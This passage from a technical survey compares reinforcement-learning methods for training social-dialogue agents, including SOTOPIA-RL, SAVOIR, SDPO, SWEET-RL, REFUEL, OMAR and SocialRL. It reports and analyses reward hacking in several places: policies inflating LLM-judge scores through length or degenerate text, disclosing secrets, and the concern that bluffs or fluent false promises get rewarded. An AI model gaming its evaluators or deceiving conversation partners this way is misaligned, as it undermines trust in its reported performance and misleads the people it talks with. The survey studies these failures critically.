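GPT-4o does this separately for three of SOTOPIA's dimensions: the goal, the relationship and the knowledge gained. SOTOPIA-RL rescales each set of rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then averages the three. In an invented conversation at the apple stall, the seller speaks three times and ends with a goal score of 8, a relationship score of 2 and a knowledge score of 4:

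| Utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How many pounds would you like?" | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 0.67 |
| "For ten pounds, I could do $1.75." | 1 × 8 = 8 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 0.42 |
| "Enjoy them, and come back soon!" | 0 × 8 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 4 = 0 | 0.33 |

The offer gets the most credit when only the goal is scored, but the question has the highest average score because it helped the sale and also drew out information the seller could not see.

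Rescaling the rewards within a single conversation removes the effect of its goal score. If the goal score had been 2 instead of 8, the goal rewards would have been 1, 2 and 0, and rescaling would still have turned them into 0.5, 1 and 0. Yu and colleagues want utterances in failed conversations to earn less, which only works if the lowest and highest values used for rescaling come from many conversations. Their formula does not specify whether they do.

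These labels exist only for finished conversations, while reinforcement learning needs rewards for new replies. Yu and colleagues therefore train a reward model, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the label from the context and the utterance. It minimises the squared error, so its best prediction is the average label for similar utterances in similar contexts. If four similar questions were labelled 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the model should learn to predict 0.5, which removes some of the luck in single conversations. They then train the policy with GRPO, sampling 16 replies to each stored context.

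### Four ways to divide a score

Yu and colleagues compared their rule, direct attribution, with three others. The comparison used only the goal reward, with the cloned model as the partner.

| Rule | Goal rewards in the apple example | SOTOPIA-Hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every utterance gets the final score | 8, 8, 8 | 5.61 | 6.76 |
| Singular: the most critical utterance gets all of it | 0, 8, 0 | 6.64 | 7.72 |
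| Scaled: the rewards must add up to the final score | 2.67, 5.33, 0 | 6.74 | 7.97 |
| Direct: each utterance gets its own share | 4, 8, 0 | 7.21 | 8.11 |
| Behaviour cloning, no reinforcement learning | none | 6.76 | 7.80 |

On the hard tasks, only direct attribution improved on cloning. Uniform rewards lowered the model's score by more than a point, probably because GRPO compares replies to the same context, and uniform labels carry almost no information about which reply is better. Any differences the reward model predicts would then be mostly noise, which GRPO magnifies. (The paper also defines uniform attribution as the final score divided by the number of utterances, which would make each reward 2.67.)

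Scaled attribution makes an utterance's reward depend on how many others deserve credit. An offer that produced the outcome alone gets 8, while an equally good offer gets 2 if three other utterances helped just as much. The reward model cannot predict from the context how many useful utterances will follow. Yu and colleagues explain the result differently. They think a judge does better with fewer constraints on the scores it gives.

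Another of their tests complicates this ranking. They used the reward models to pick the best of several replies from the cloned model, without any reinforcement learning. The goal score on the hard tasks was 7.20 with scaled attribution, 7.07 with singular and 6.97 with direct. The full three-dimension reward model scored 6.85, barely above cloning. So the reward model that produced the best policy was not the best at choosing replies. It's unclear whether direct labels identify good utterances more accurately or just suit the training better.

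Combining the dimensions made a larger difference. Rewarding only the relationship gave a goal score of 7.24 on the hard tasks, as good as rewarding the goal itself, and rewarding only knowledge gave 6.93. Rewarding all three together gave 7.81. The results look sensitive to the weights, although Yu and colleagues describe equal weights as a robust choice. Doubling the weight of the goal lowered the goal score to 7.05, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30, below the score for cloning.

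### Does hindsight matter?

To test this, Yu and colleagues made a second set of labels, for which the judge saw only the conversation up to the utterance it was scoring. They kept the rest of the training the same. On the hard tasks, the model trained on labels made with hindsight reached a goal score of 7.81. The model trained on labels made without hindsight reached 6.69, about the same as cloning alone (6.76).

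This is the best evidence for the method, because both versions use the same kind of judge and a reward model that is given only the context. In one version, the judge is also given the rest of the dialogue, so its labels can reflect whether the buyer answered the question and whether the answer led to a sale. Without the rest of the dialogue, the judge has to predict these outcomes, and the reward model can learn only to reproduce its predictions.

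Rewards without hindsight may still be useful. AMPO's judge has no hindsight either, and plain GRPO with that judge still improved on cloning, though only slightly on the hard tasks with GPT-4o as partner. But that judge scored each new reply without a reward model in between, and it scored progress instead of importance.

Hindsight labels are fairly consistent between judges. Four people labeled the utterances in 20 conversations, and their labels correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.64 to 0.77 and with one another's at 0.72 to 0.93. Labels from weaker language models also correlated with GPT-4o's at above 0.7. But this agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. Someone who knows that a sale went through will tend to find reasons for it in what the seller said, and several judges can find the same wrong reason. None of them saw what would have happened if the seller had said something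 else. Hindsight labeling also rewards any utterance that worked, including a misleading claim.

### What the judge saw and what people saw

Yu and colleagues concluded that their improvement did not come from reward hacking. For each method, they took 28 conversations, two from each hard scenario, and had two annotators rate the goal score of each one without knowing which model had produced it.

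| Training | Judge's goal score | Human goal score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Direct attribution, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

People rated SOTOPIA-RL higher than SOTOPIA-π, so the training did help, but the improvement was 0.48 points in their ratings and 0.97 in the judge's. Going from one dimension to three raised the judge's score by 0.60 and the human score by 0.09, so most of the gain from the extra dimensions appeared only in the judge's scores. With 28 conversations per method, the human averages are too imprecise to rule out a larger benefit. The judge's averages also equal those for the full hard test, so they apparently include conversations that people did not rate.

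The paper also cites the correlation between judge and human scores, which was 0.67 for SOTOPIA-π and 0.87 for SOTOPIA-RL. A correlation measures how closely the judge and the human raters agree on which conversations went better. It would not change if the judge added two points to every score, so it cannot show that the improvement in the judge's scores is real.

SOTOPIA-RL also scored higher than cloning with each of five language models as judge, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. With five different partners, the gain ranged from 0.17 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.48 with GPT-4o. These results rule out a policy that exploits the quirks of one judge or partner, but the policy could still be exploiting a preference that language models share.

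Length is one possible explanation. The cloned model used 37 words per utterance and SOTOPIA-RL used 77. Longer utterances may contain more offers and reasons, but they may also impress a judge more than they persuade a partner. The policy also became worse at keeping secrets, which the reward left out. Over all tasks, its secret score fell from −0.09 to −0.61, where 0 means no disclosure. Because the policy gave away more private information, its higher goal score does not clearly show that it became more skilled at strategic conversation. The results support a real improvement, but a smaller one than the judge reported, and they do not rule out some reward hacking.

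### SAVOIR: what would have happened without it?

In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that SOTOPIA-RL's judge considers only the conversation that took place. An utterance can put the speaker in a strong position even if the conversation then goes wrong. They propose using simulated continuations to measure an utterance by the results it makes possible, and dividing the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory.

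The Shapley value answers a question about teams: if several people produce something together, how much of it is due to each? In SAVOIR, the team members are one agent's utterances. Suppose the seller makes two, the question about quantity and the offer for ten pounds. Without either, the conversation is worth 2 points on average. With only the question it is worth 4, with only the offer 3, and with both 8. What an utterance adds depends on whether the other is already there, so the rule considers both orders of adding them and takes the average:

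| Order | Question adds | Offer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Question, then offer | 4 − 2 = 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Offer, then question | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The credits add up to 6, which is the whole improvement from 2 to 8. For n utterances, the credit of utterance i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other utterances and v is the value of a set. The factor with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the utterances in S come before i. The rule also gives equal credit to utterances that contribute equally, and none to an utterance that never changes the value.

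Feng and colleagues get the values from simulations, which they call rollouts. To find the value of the offer alone, they delete the question and the buyer's answer from the history. The policy and a simulated partner then continue the conversation to its end, and the judge scores the result on the goal, the relationship and knowledge, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The value is the average weighted score over two such continuations.

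An agent that speaks eight times has 256 possible sets of utterances, and the number doubles with each further utterance. SAVOIR therefore samples only 12n + 2 sets for n utterances, up to 200, and more often samples sets that contain almost none or almost all of the utterances. Eight utterances require 98 sets and 196 simulated continuations. SAVOIR then uses weighted regression to fit a credit for each utterance, so that the credits in each set add up as closely as possible to that set's measured value.

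Feng and colleagues report that the simulations for 7,500 conversations take 20 hours on two A100 graphics processors. That would mean about 20 simulated continuations per second, which seems very fast. Elsewhere they give 7,500 as the number of labelled utterances, which would mean far fewer conversations and a more plausible speed. Either way, the simulations are run only once, before reinforcement learning starts. A reward model then learns to predict the credits, as in SOTOPIA-RL, and the finished policy takes no more compute to run than another model of its size.

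#### Where the guarantees stop

Shapley values have a firm mathematical basis, but before training, SAVOIR rescales them within each conversation so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 10. In the apple example, 3.5 and 2.5 become 10 and 0, so the offer, which added 2.5 points, gets the same reward as an utterance that added nothing. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, four utterances with credits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3 get rewards of 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The rewards no longer add up to the improvement, and they cannot show whether the conversation as a whole went well.

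Deleting utterances also creates odd conversations. If the seller's last line is "Then it's a deal at that price" and the line that named the price is gone, the simulation measures how two language models respond to a broken dialogue. Deletion also compares an utterance with saying nothing, whereas reinforcement learning requires comparing it with other things the policy might have said. An offer of $1.65 may be far better than silence and still worse than an offer of $1.75. GRPO later compares alternative utterances, but it scores them with a reward model trained on comparisons with silence.

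#### SAVOIR's results

On SOTOPIA-Hard with GPT-4o as partner, SAVOIR reached a goal score of 7.18, and Feng and colleagues' rerun of SOTOPIA-RL reached 6.68. Rewarding each utterance by its own simulated value, without dividing credit, gave 6.89. Dividing credit without simulations gave 6.96. The description of this last version is puzzling. It says that every set of utterances gets the value of the final outcome, but then no utterance would add anything and every credit would be zero.

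How much SAVOIR improves on SOTOPIA-RL depends on which SOTOPIA-RL result it is compared with. Yu and colleagues reported a SOTOPIA-RL score of 7.17 in their main comparison, 0.01 below SAVOIR, and 7.39 in their test of different partners. The rerun used the official code but less computing power. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, AMPO and LHRL-VGR both scored higher than all of these, with the same base model and partner.

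SAVOIR's reported lead over SOTOPIA-RL in self-play over all tasks, 8.43 to 7.80, may be based on the wrong score for SOTOPIA-RL. The 7.80 and the overall score beside it match those that Yu and colleagues report for behaviour cloning. They report 8.57 for SOTOPIA-RL, with the cloned model as partner. On the hard tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partner, SAVOIR led by 0.10 points. Its goal score was 10.7 per cent lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro as partner than with Claude, and 17.8 per cent lower with Gemini 3 Pro.

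The human evaluation was more favourable to SAVOIR. Five annotators rated how strategic the responses were in the 14 hard scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5, giving SAVOIR 4.06 and SOTOPIA-RL 3.41. They also compared how the two reward models divided credit, and found SAVOIR's division fairer in 67.1 per cent of cases and SOTOPIA-RL's in 15.7 per cent. Agreement among the annotators was moderate. These ratings suggest that SAVOIR's credits are more sensible, though it is unclear from the goal scores how much that improves the policy.

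### SDPO: replaying the conversation from a mistake

Another way to find out what an utterance contributed is to replace it and see how the conversation turns out. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) take conversations with a goal score below 7 and ask GPT-4o to find the turn where the agent went wrong. They generate five new endings from the history before that turn and keep the best one if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o then selects the part of the new ending that made the difference, usually three turns long, and the researchers pair it with a segment of the same length from the original for training.

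The policy learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text without a separate reward model. Both segments must have the same number of turns, because otherwise a constant in the derivation does not cancel. When Ma and colleagues paired three rejected turns with one preferred turn, the trained model could no longer hold a conversation.

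With GPT-4o as its partner, the cloned Llama-3.1-8B policy had a goal score of 7.53 over all tasks. Training on single turns raised the score to 7.80, on whole conversations to 8.02, and on segments chosen by GPT-4o to 8.13. Training on fixed three-turn segments raised it to 8.10, so much of the benefit comes from the segments' length and less from where GPT-4o cuts them.

Both versions share the same history up to the mistake, which makes this a fairer comparison than one between two unrelated conversations. But the partner's replies also vary, so the best of five endings may be the one with the most obliging partner. GPT-4o may also misidentify the turn where the mistake occurs. Three of the researchers checked 40 cases and, on average, judged its choice correct in 27, ambiguous in 11 and wrong in 2. In the ambiguous cases, they found the choice reasonable but couldn't tell whether it was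 the best one.

### SWEET-RL: a critic with access to hidden information

All these methods evaluate utterances without certainty about the partner, but in a simulation the trainer knows everything. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this knowledge. The agent writes a Python function for a simulated colleague, who has a reference solution but describes it only when asked. The agent has ten rounds to ask questions and submit its code, and succeeds if the code passes ten hidden tests.

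During training, a critic (a model that estimates the advantage of each utterance) receives the dialogue history and the reference solution, while the policy receives only the history. The critic is trained on pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other, so that its estimated advantages have a higher sum in the better conversation. The policy then generates 16 replies to each stored context, the critic ranks them, and DPO makes replies from the top half more probable than replies from the bottom half. Neither the critic nor the reference solution is needed after training.

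Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 22.4 per cent of the tasks before training and in 40.4 per cent after it, the same rate as GPT-4o. When the critic had access only to the history, and not to the reference solution, the success rate after training was 31.2 per cent. DPO on whole conversations, which uses no critic, reached 34.4 per cent, so the lead over this simpler method came entirely from the hidden information. Access to that information is not enough by itself, however. In a separate test, an untrained language model judged the replies with the reference solution available, and it helped much less because the length and format of the replies skewed its judgments.

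#### When is the advantage legitimate?

In SWEET-RL, the colleague wants the agent to know what the reference solution contains, whereas a buyer in a negotiation gains from hiding their limit. Giving the critic that limit does not directly reveal it to the policy, which still has to act on the dialogue history. Whether training with this critic helps the policy act well under uncertainty depends on how the critic uses the limit.

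Suppose a seller whose own limit is $1.60 must name a final price. Given the conversation so far, the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $1.80 or $1.65. Asking $1.75 earns 15 cents if the limit is $1.80 and nothing if it is $1.65, an average of 7.5 cents, while asking $1.65 earns 5 cents either way. A critic that is given the buyer's limit scores the $1.75 price 15 in some training conversations and 0 in others. The policy's input does not distinguish these conversations, so training averages the scores to 7.5, the correct value for a seller who does not know the buyer's limit.

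This works only if the critic also receives the history. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that critics given only the hidden state are theoretically unsound, while those given both the state and the history produce unbiased estimates. For example, a seller who has already revealed her own limit can expect less from a buyer whose limit is $1.80, and a critic given only the buyer's limit would miss this. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) confirms that the bias also occurs in episodes of finite length, such as conversations. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state instead of the complete state, so it could receive the buyer's price limit without the rest of the buyer's profile.

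These results apply to averages of numerical values, but SWEET-RL trains on rankings. The critic ranks $1.75 above $1.65 with the $1.80 buyer and reverses the ranking with the $1.65 buyer. If both buyers are equally common, the rankings cancel and the policy learns no preference, even though one price earns 50% more on average than the other. This matters more with private goals, where the best utterance often depends on the secret, than in SWEET-RL's programming tasks, where asking about a missing detail is useful whatever the detail is.

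The critic must also value an utterance by what a policy without the private information will achieve afterwards. Asking about the budget looks like a wasted turn to someone who knows the buyer would pay $1.80, because the seller could just ask for that price. SWEET-RL's critic learns from conversations in which the agent did not have the answer, so it can learn that questions lead to success. A language model that sees both goals and is prompted for scores, like AMPO's judge, gets no such training to correct this error.

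Finally, the hidden facts have to vary. If a training scenario always has the same buyer with the same limit, a critic that is given the limit will keep rewarding the price that suits it, and the policy can memorise that price without learning to find out the limit. The same can happen without a critic if the final score shows which price worked. Tests on new scenarios would expose this memorisation, and drawing a new limit for each training conversation would prevent it.

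## Training on whole conversations

In whole-conversation training, the policy talks with a partner until the conversation ends, and the trainer then updates the policy based on the outcome. This method does not need a judge to predict the effect of each utterance, but the trainer must generate the partner's replies as well as the policy's, and must decide how much credit each utterance gets for the outcome.

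### Two errors that single turns allow

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy improves its average result fastest. For conversations it is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) × Q(oₜ, aₜ) ].

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the change to the model's parameters that makes utterance aₜ more probable in context oₜ. Q(oₜ, aₜ) is the expected final result if the agent says aₜ and then follows the current policy. E is the average over conversations generated with the current policy. Training therefore weights each utterance by its expected final result, using only contexts that the current policy reaches.

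Single-turn training takes the contexts in this formula from stored conversations and replaces Q with an immediate score from a judge or reward model.

Suppose the apple seller has a goal score of 4. She could bluff that another customer has offered $1.85, or she could ask how many pounds the buyer wants. The bluff impresses the judge, but two turns later the buyer finds out the other customer does not exist. The question changes nothing at first, but it reveals that the buyer needs forty pounds, and they agree on a good price for all forty.

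| Utterance | Score before | Score right after | Final score | AMPO's progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 4 | 7 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Question | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

If a GRPO group contained only these two replies, single-turn training would give the bluff an advantage of +1 and the question −1, while using the final scores would reverse the signs.

The stored contexts cause a separate error. They come from a cloned seller who seldom bluffs, so they include hardly any buyers who have just caught her bluffing. Once training has taught the policy to bluff, it repeatedly faces such buyers with almost no practice in responding to them. Similarly, the question helps only a seller who can turn an answer like "forty pounds" into a bulk offer, and she cannot learn to do that if buyers in the stored conversations rarely give such answers. Because the question's value depends on what the policy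 has learned to say next, a score from before training can become outdated.

The two methods give the same update on average if the contexts come from the current policy's own conversations and the immediate score equals Q plus an amount that depends only on the context. That amount makes no difference because it shifts the scores of all replies to that context equally. The condition on the score is easy to meet for the last utterance of a conversation, since nothing remains to predict. For earlier utterances, it requires the trainer to keep an up-to-date forecast of the outcome. With such a forecast, a trainer can do multi-turn reinforcement learning through single-turn updates, as *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) does.

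### ArCHer: a learned forecast as the reward

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, had already built an algorithm of this kind. It trains one model to estimate Q and a second, a value model like PPO's, to estimate V. The Q model minimises

(Q(oₜ, aₜ) − rₜ − γV(oₜ₊₁))².

Suppose the seller asks her question and the buyer answers "forty pounds". There is no reward yet, but if the V model predicts 7.5 for the new context, training moves Q for the question towards 7.5 (with γ at 1). This passes information about outcomes back through the conversation one turn at a time.

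The policy then writes a reply to a context from its past conversations and receives Q − V as its reward at the end of the utterance. The update is single-turn in form, but the reward estimates the utterance's long-term advantage. The store of conversations grows as the policy trains, so the contexts are more up to date than a fixed collection from a cloned model, though many still come from earlier versions of the policy.

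Zhou and colleagues argue that single-turn rewards teach an agent to put everything it knows into one answer, because asking a question first earns no reward. They also wanted to reuse old conversations, which PPO discards after each update. In their tests, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many interactions as methods like PPO. Its weakness is that the policy can learn only as much as the Q and V models have learned from the outcomes.

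### REFUEL: two endings from the same context

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) addresses both errors without a value model. Its algorithm, REFUEL, has the current policy talk with a simulated user, then picks a turn at random. The policy writes a second reply at that turn, and both versions of the conversation continue to the end. A reward model scores the two complete conversations.

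Because both versions start from the same context, the difference between their scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the two replies. One pair can mislead, since the user's answers vary, but the average over many pairs is correct. REFUEL then fits the new policy so that

(1/η) × [ln(π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)) − ln(π_new(a′ | o) / π_old(a′ | o))]

comes as close as possible to the difference in scores between reply a and reply a′. The constant η controls the size of the step. If the question ends at 8 and the bluff at 2, the difference is 6. With η at 0.1, the fit makes the question about 1.8 times as probable relative to the bluff as it was before. Any amount that depends only on the context cancels out of the difference, so REFUEL never has to estimate it.

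Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. They also trained versions that corrected only one of the two errors. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original.

| Contexts | What training optimises | Average win rate | Win rate at turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Last turn only | 51.5% | 48.4% |
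| Current policy's own | Last turn only | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Stored | Every turn, by the final result | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Current policy's own (REFUEL) | Every turn, by the final result | 56.3% | 59.4% |

The first three rows use REBEL, a single-turn algorithm with the same kind of update as REFUEL, so the comparison is unusually clean. Each correction adds about 2.7 points on its own, and the two together add 4.8. A second round of REFUEL raised the average slightly, to 56.6 per cent. The gains come late in the conversation. At the first turn, REFUEL won 54.6 per cent of comparisons, while last-turn training on stored contexts won 60.0 per cent.

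In another test, the user's questions came from existing dialogues and did not depend on the model's answers. On one of the two datasets, optimising every turn from stored contexts reduced the win rate to 34.4 per cent. Last-turn training on stored contexts reached 70.4 per cent, and REFUEL reached 79.6 per cent. Optimising for the final result can therefore make a model worse if the contexts are wrong.

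These results do not transfer directly to negotiation. The simulated user's role was to seek help, with no opposing goal and no information to conceal. The last-turn versions also differ from AMPO, which trains on contexts from all stages and relies on a judge to score progress. Last-turn training does not require forecasting the rest of the conversation, but it does not train the policy to open one.

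Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training data cover, provided that the fit is accurate. Coverage means that the policies used in training sometimes reach the contexts that the policy to be matched would reach, and sometimes give the same responses there. For example, an apple seller who never asks about quantity cannot learn that asking helps, however long her conversations are.

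### OMAR: one model in every role

Unlike REFUEL, which trains only one side of the conversation, *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains all sides at once. In its method, OMAR, one model plays every participant, each with its own persona and goal. At each turn, the model writes an utterance for every participant simultaneously and adds them all to the shared history. When the conversation ends, each participant receives its own reward, and the same model is then updated on all participants' utterances.

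For SOTOPIA, Jiang and colleagues started with supervised training of Qwen2.5-7B. The model then continued about 3,200 conversations from their first few lines, with up to five turns for each participant. GPT-5 scored each participant on all seven SOTOPIA dimensions, and the combined score was the reward.

#### Advantages by turn, then by token

Plain PPO would treat such a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. If each of a participant's five utterances has 60 tokens, the first word is 300 steps away from the reward, and the estimated advantages of early tokens become very noisy. OMAR therefore calculates advantages in two stages:

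1. **By turn.** Each turn counts as one step, and the value model's prediction at its last token serves as the value of the turn. PPO's usual method passes the final reward back over at most five steps. With a decay factor of 0.9 per turn, the result counts about two thirds as much for the first turn as for the fifth.
2. **By token.** The advantage of a turn becomes a reward at the end of that turn, and the same method distributes it over the tokens of the utterance.

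OMAR uses PPO because GRPO's group average does not suit conversations. GRPO compares independent attempts at the same task, but participants in a conversation have different tasks and affect each other's results. Suppose the apple seller ends with a score of 8 and the buyer with 6. Their average is 7, so GRPO would give the seller an advantage of +1 and the buyer −1, even if 6 is an excellent result for that buyer. If both ended with 8, both advantages would be 0 and neither would learn anything. GRPO would therefore reward participants for outscoring each other. PPO's value model allows each score to be compared with what someone in that position could expect.

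#### Reward hacking

Jiang and colleagues found that the model exploited the credit that a final reward gives to bad turns in conversations that end well. It repeated its instructions, mixed languages and produced other degenerate text, and could still get a high reward. The problem is worse in zero-sum games, where one side always wins however badly everyone plays. They used three countermeasures:

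- Supervised training on good conversations comes first, so that the model starts with natural language and the right format.
- GPT-5 checks whether each utterance sounds natural, shows some reasoning, has the right format and avoids the known kinds of degenerate text. An utterance that fails gets a turn-level reward of zero, even if the conversation ends well.
- Training stops early if many turns fail these checks, or if the model's choice of words keeps becoming more random.

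Without these measures, training easily failed and produced little of use. Even with them, Jiang and colleagues call reward hacking a central unsolved problem. The filter catches broken language, but a fluent false promise would pass its checks. The filter also reintroduces a turn-by-turn judge, which a reward for the final outcome was supposed to make unnecessary.

In tests of 100 conversations with the untrained model as partner, OMAR's model scored moderately higher than a model trained with SOTOPIA-RL, with a larger lead on skills such as seeking compromise. The longer horizon may not be the cause, because OMAR's reward covered all seven dimensions, compared with three for SOTOPIA-RL's, and OMAR used GPT-5 judges in both training and testing.

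### SocialRL: a reward at every turn

In SocialRL, Wang and colleagues combine whole conversations with detailed feedback on each utterance. The policy plays out dialogues of 10 to 20 turns, and PPO calculates the advantages. After every utterance, a reward model, Qwen3.5-35B, scores six qualities:

- progress towards the speaker's goal
- choice of tactics
- attention to the partner's feelings
- consistency with the character
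- coherence with the conversation so far
- quality as a single turn, which includes being concise and not closing too early

For each quality, the reward model generates two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to that point in the conversation, and the score is the share of criteria that the utterance meets. In a negotiation over apples, one criterion might be whether the seller makes a concrete offer. The reward model also classifies the conversation as early, middle or late and weights the qualities by stage. Rapport, character and coherence count most early on, and goals and tactics count most in the middle. The late-stage weights balance closing the matter with keeping the relationship intact.

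The reward for each turn is 0.3 times the weighted average of the six scores, and the last turn also receives a reward for the outcome. If a full success is worth 1, as in the paper's goal test, ten utterances that pass every criterion earn three times as much as the success, before discounting. The policy therefore gets a training signal even from failed conversations, but it can also increase its reward by accumulating high turn scores. In an audit of 100 dialogues, human ratings correlated with the turn scores at 0.82 and with the final goal judgements at 0.93.

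Some parts of the reward matter more than others. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as its partner, the full method achieved the goal in 63.3 per cent of conversations. This fell to 55.3 per cent without the score for goal progress and to 56.1 per cent without the score for tactics. Removing the score for attention to feelings lowered goal achievement by only 1.5 points but damaged the relationship most. The full method changes the weights by stage, and it achieved the goal 2.4 points more often than the best fixed set of weights, which reached 60.9 per cent.

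#### Why a value model might lower variance

Wang and colleagues chose PPO over GRPO because of noise. Suppose two apple sellers are halfway through their conversations. One has a friendly buyer and an expected final score of 8, while the other has a suspicious buyer and an expected score of 3. The first seller then makes a careless remark and ends at 7, and the second finds the right words and ends at 5.

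| Baseline | Careless remark | Right words |
|---|---|---|
| Value model: 8 and 3 | −1 | +2 |
| Shared average: 5.5 for both | +1.5 | −0.5 |

The shared average rewards the careless remark because the buyer was friendly. GRPO uses a baseline of this kind when it samples several whole conversations from one starting point and pools their rewards. Lewis and colleagues did something similar in 2017, when they subtracted a running average of past scores from the result of each negotiation. Such errors cancel out over many conversations, since a baseline that ignores the chosen utterance does not change the average gradient. But they add noise, which SocialRL's analysis puts at approximately

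Δ = Σₜ E[ ‖∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)‖² × (V(oₜ) − bₜ)² ],

where bₜ is the shared baseline for turn t. The more the prospects differ between conversations at the same turn, the larger this term becomes.

The derivation assumes that the value model is perfect, that the noise from different turns is uncorrelated, and that the size of an utterance's gradient is unrelated to how far the result beats expectations. A real value model's errors add noise, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO would be the less noisy method if those errors were large enough. The argument also does not apply to GRPO in single-turn training, where all the replies in a group answer the same context, so their average reward estimates that context's value.

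Sampling conversations in groups also means that a fixed number of conversations covers fewer scenarios. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) compares training methods using 384 conversations each. The group-based methods needed four conversations for each version of a scenario, so they covered 48 scenarios. PPO used two per version and covered all 96.

### Does the longer horizon help?

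SocialRL's main test uses 259 scenarios from a benchmark based on SOTOPIA-π. The judge counts a goal as achieved only if it can quote a clear agreement from the partner, so a polite but vague reply counts as a failure. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over four partners except for two variants, which Wang and colleagues ran only with GPT-5.5.

| Training | Horizon | Reward | Average | GPT-5.5 as partner |
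|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3% | 52.5% |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 47.4% | 57.9% |
| SOTOPIA-RL (GRPO) | One utterance | Labels made with hindsight | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| ArCHer | Whole conversation | Outcome only | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| PPO | Whole conversation | Outcome only | – | 53.2% |
| Multi-turn GRPO | Whole conversation | Outcome and six turn scores | – | 53.4% |
| SocialRL (PPO) | Whole conversation | Outcome and six turn scores | 52.3% | 63.3% |

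Training on whole conversations was not enough to improve the policy. ArCHer, which was trained this way with only the outcome as reward, did slightly worse than the untrained model. PPO with the same kind of reward gained 0.7 points with GPT-5.5 as partner, which is about the size of the variation between repeated evaluations.

PPO with the six turn scores improved on the untrained model by 10.8 points. GRPO with the turn scores gained 0.9 points and PPO without them gained 0.7, so nearly all of the benefit depends on having both. Adding the turn scores to PPO gained 10.1 points, and replacing GRPO with PPO gained 9.9 points when the rewards were the same, but these two effects overlap and cannot be added together.

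SocialRL scored 3.7 points higher than SOTOPIA-RL on average and 2.8 points higher with GPT-5.5. This lead is usually cited as evidence for the longer horizon, but the two methods differ in their algorithms and the source of their contexts as well as their rewards. SOTOPIA-RL's labels also include hindsight about the rest of the conversation, so its training is not purely short-sighted. And SOTOPIA-RL scored 7.1 points higher than multi-turn GRPO, which had the longer horizon and more detailed feedback.

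Wang and colleagues do not compare SocialRL with single-turn training on the same six scores. The simplest way to do so would be to keep PPO, the partners and the live conversations, but set the discount factor γ to zero so that later rewards don't count towards earlier utterances. Any remaining lead for SocialRL would then come from counting later rewards. They also don't report a run with the same scores but stored contexts, which would measure how much outdated contexts hurt performance. They repeated each evaluation five times, but that does not show how much the results would change if they trained the model again.

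They do offer a conversation as evidence of long-range strategy. Ethan has to get his friend Benjamin to play faster in a board game without offending him. The untrained model tells Benjamin to take his time, and Benjamin sets himself a limit. The SocialRL model proposes a timer, agrees on ninety seconds and achieves its goal. But Benjamin opened the two conversations differently, and with the SocialRL model he had just said that the others should call a timer if he stalled again. Proposing one was a good reply, but a single-turn reward would also have favoured it.

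Evidence from other kinds of tasks is more encouraging. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measures how often a model succeeds at least once in K attempts. If training only made a model use its existing abilities more reliably, the untrained model should catch up as K grows. Earlier studies of single-turn tasks had found no gain beyond what the untrained model could reach, but after multi-turn training, the trained model stayed ahead as K grew. Whole-episode training can therefore produce successes that the original model does not reach even with repeated attempts, though this result may not extend to conversations with private goals.

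The partner also affects which method scores higher. On SOTOPIA-Hard, SOTOPIA-RL scored 6.92 and SocialRL scored 6.34 when the partner was an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. With each of the other three partners, SocialRL scored at least 1.2 points higher than SOTOPIA-RL. The paper describes training its policies against the same four partners, so SocialRL's lead may partly come from having trained with them.

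### Choosing the training partner

A frozen partner is the simplest choice because it stays the same while the policy learns. But the policy can learn to rely on that partner's habits. Suppose a simulated buyer gives in after three refusals 90% of the time, while other buyers do so 30% of the time. If a sale is worth 10 points, a seller that has learned to refuse three times averages 9 points in training and 3 with other buyers. Lewis and colleagues' negotiator had this problem when it negotiated with people.

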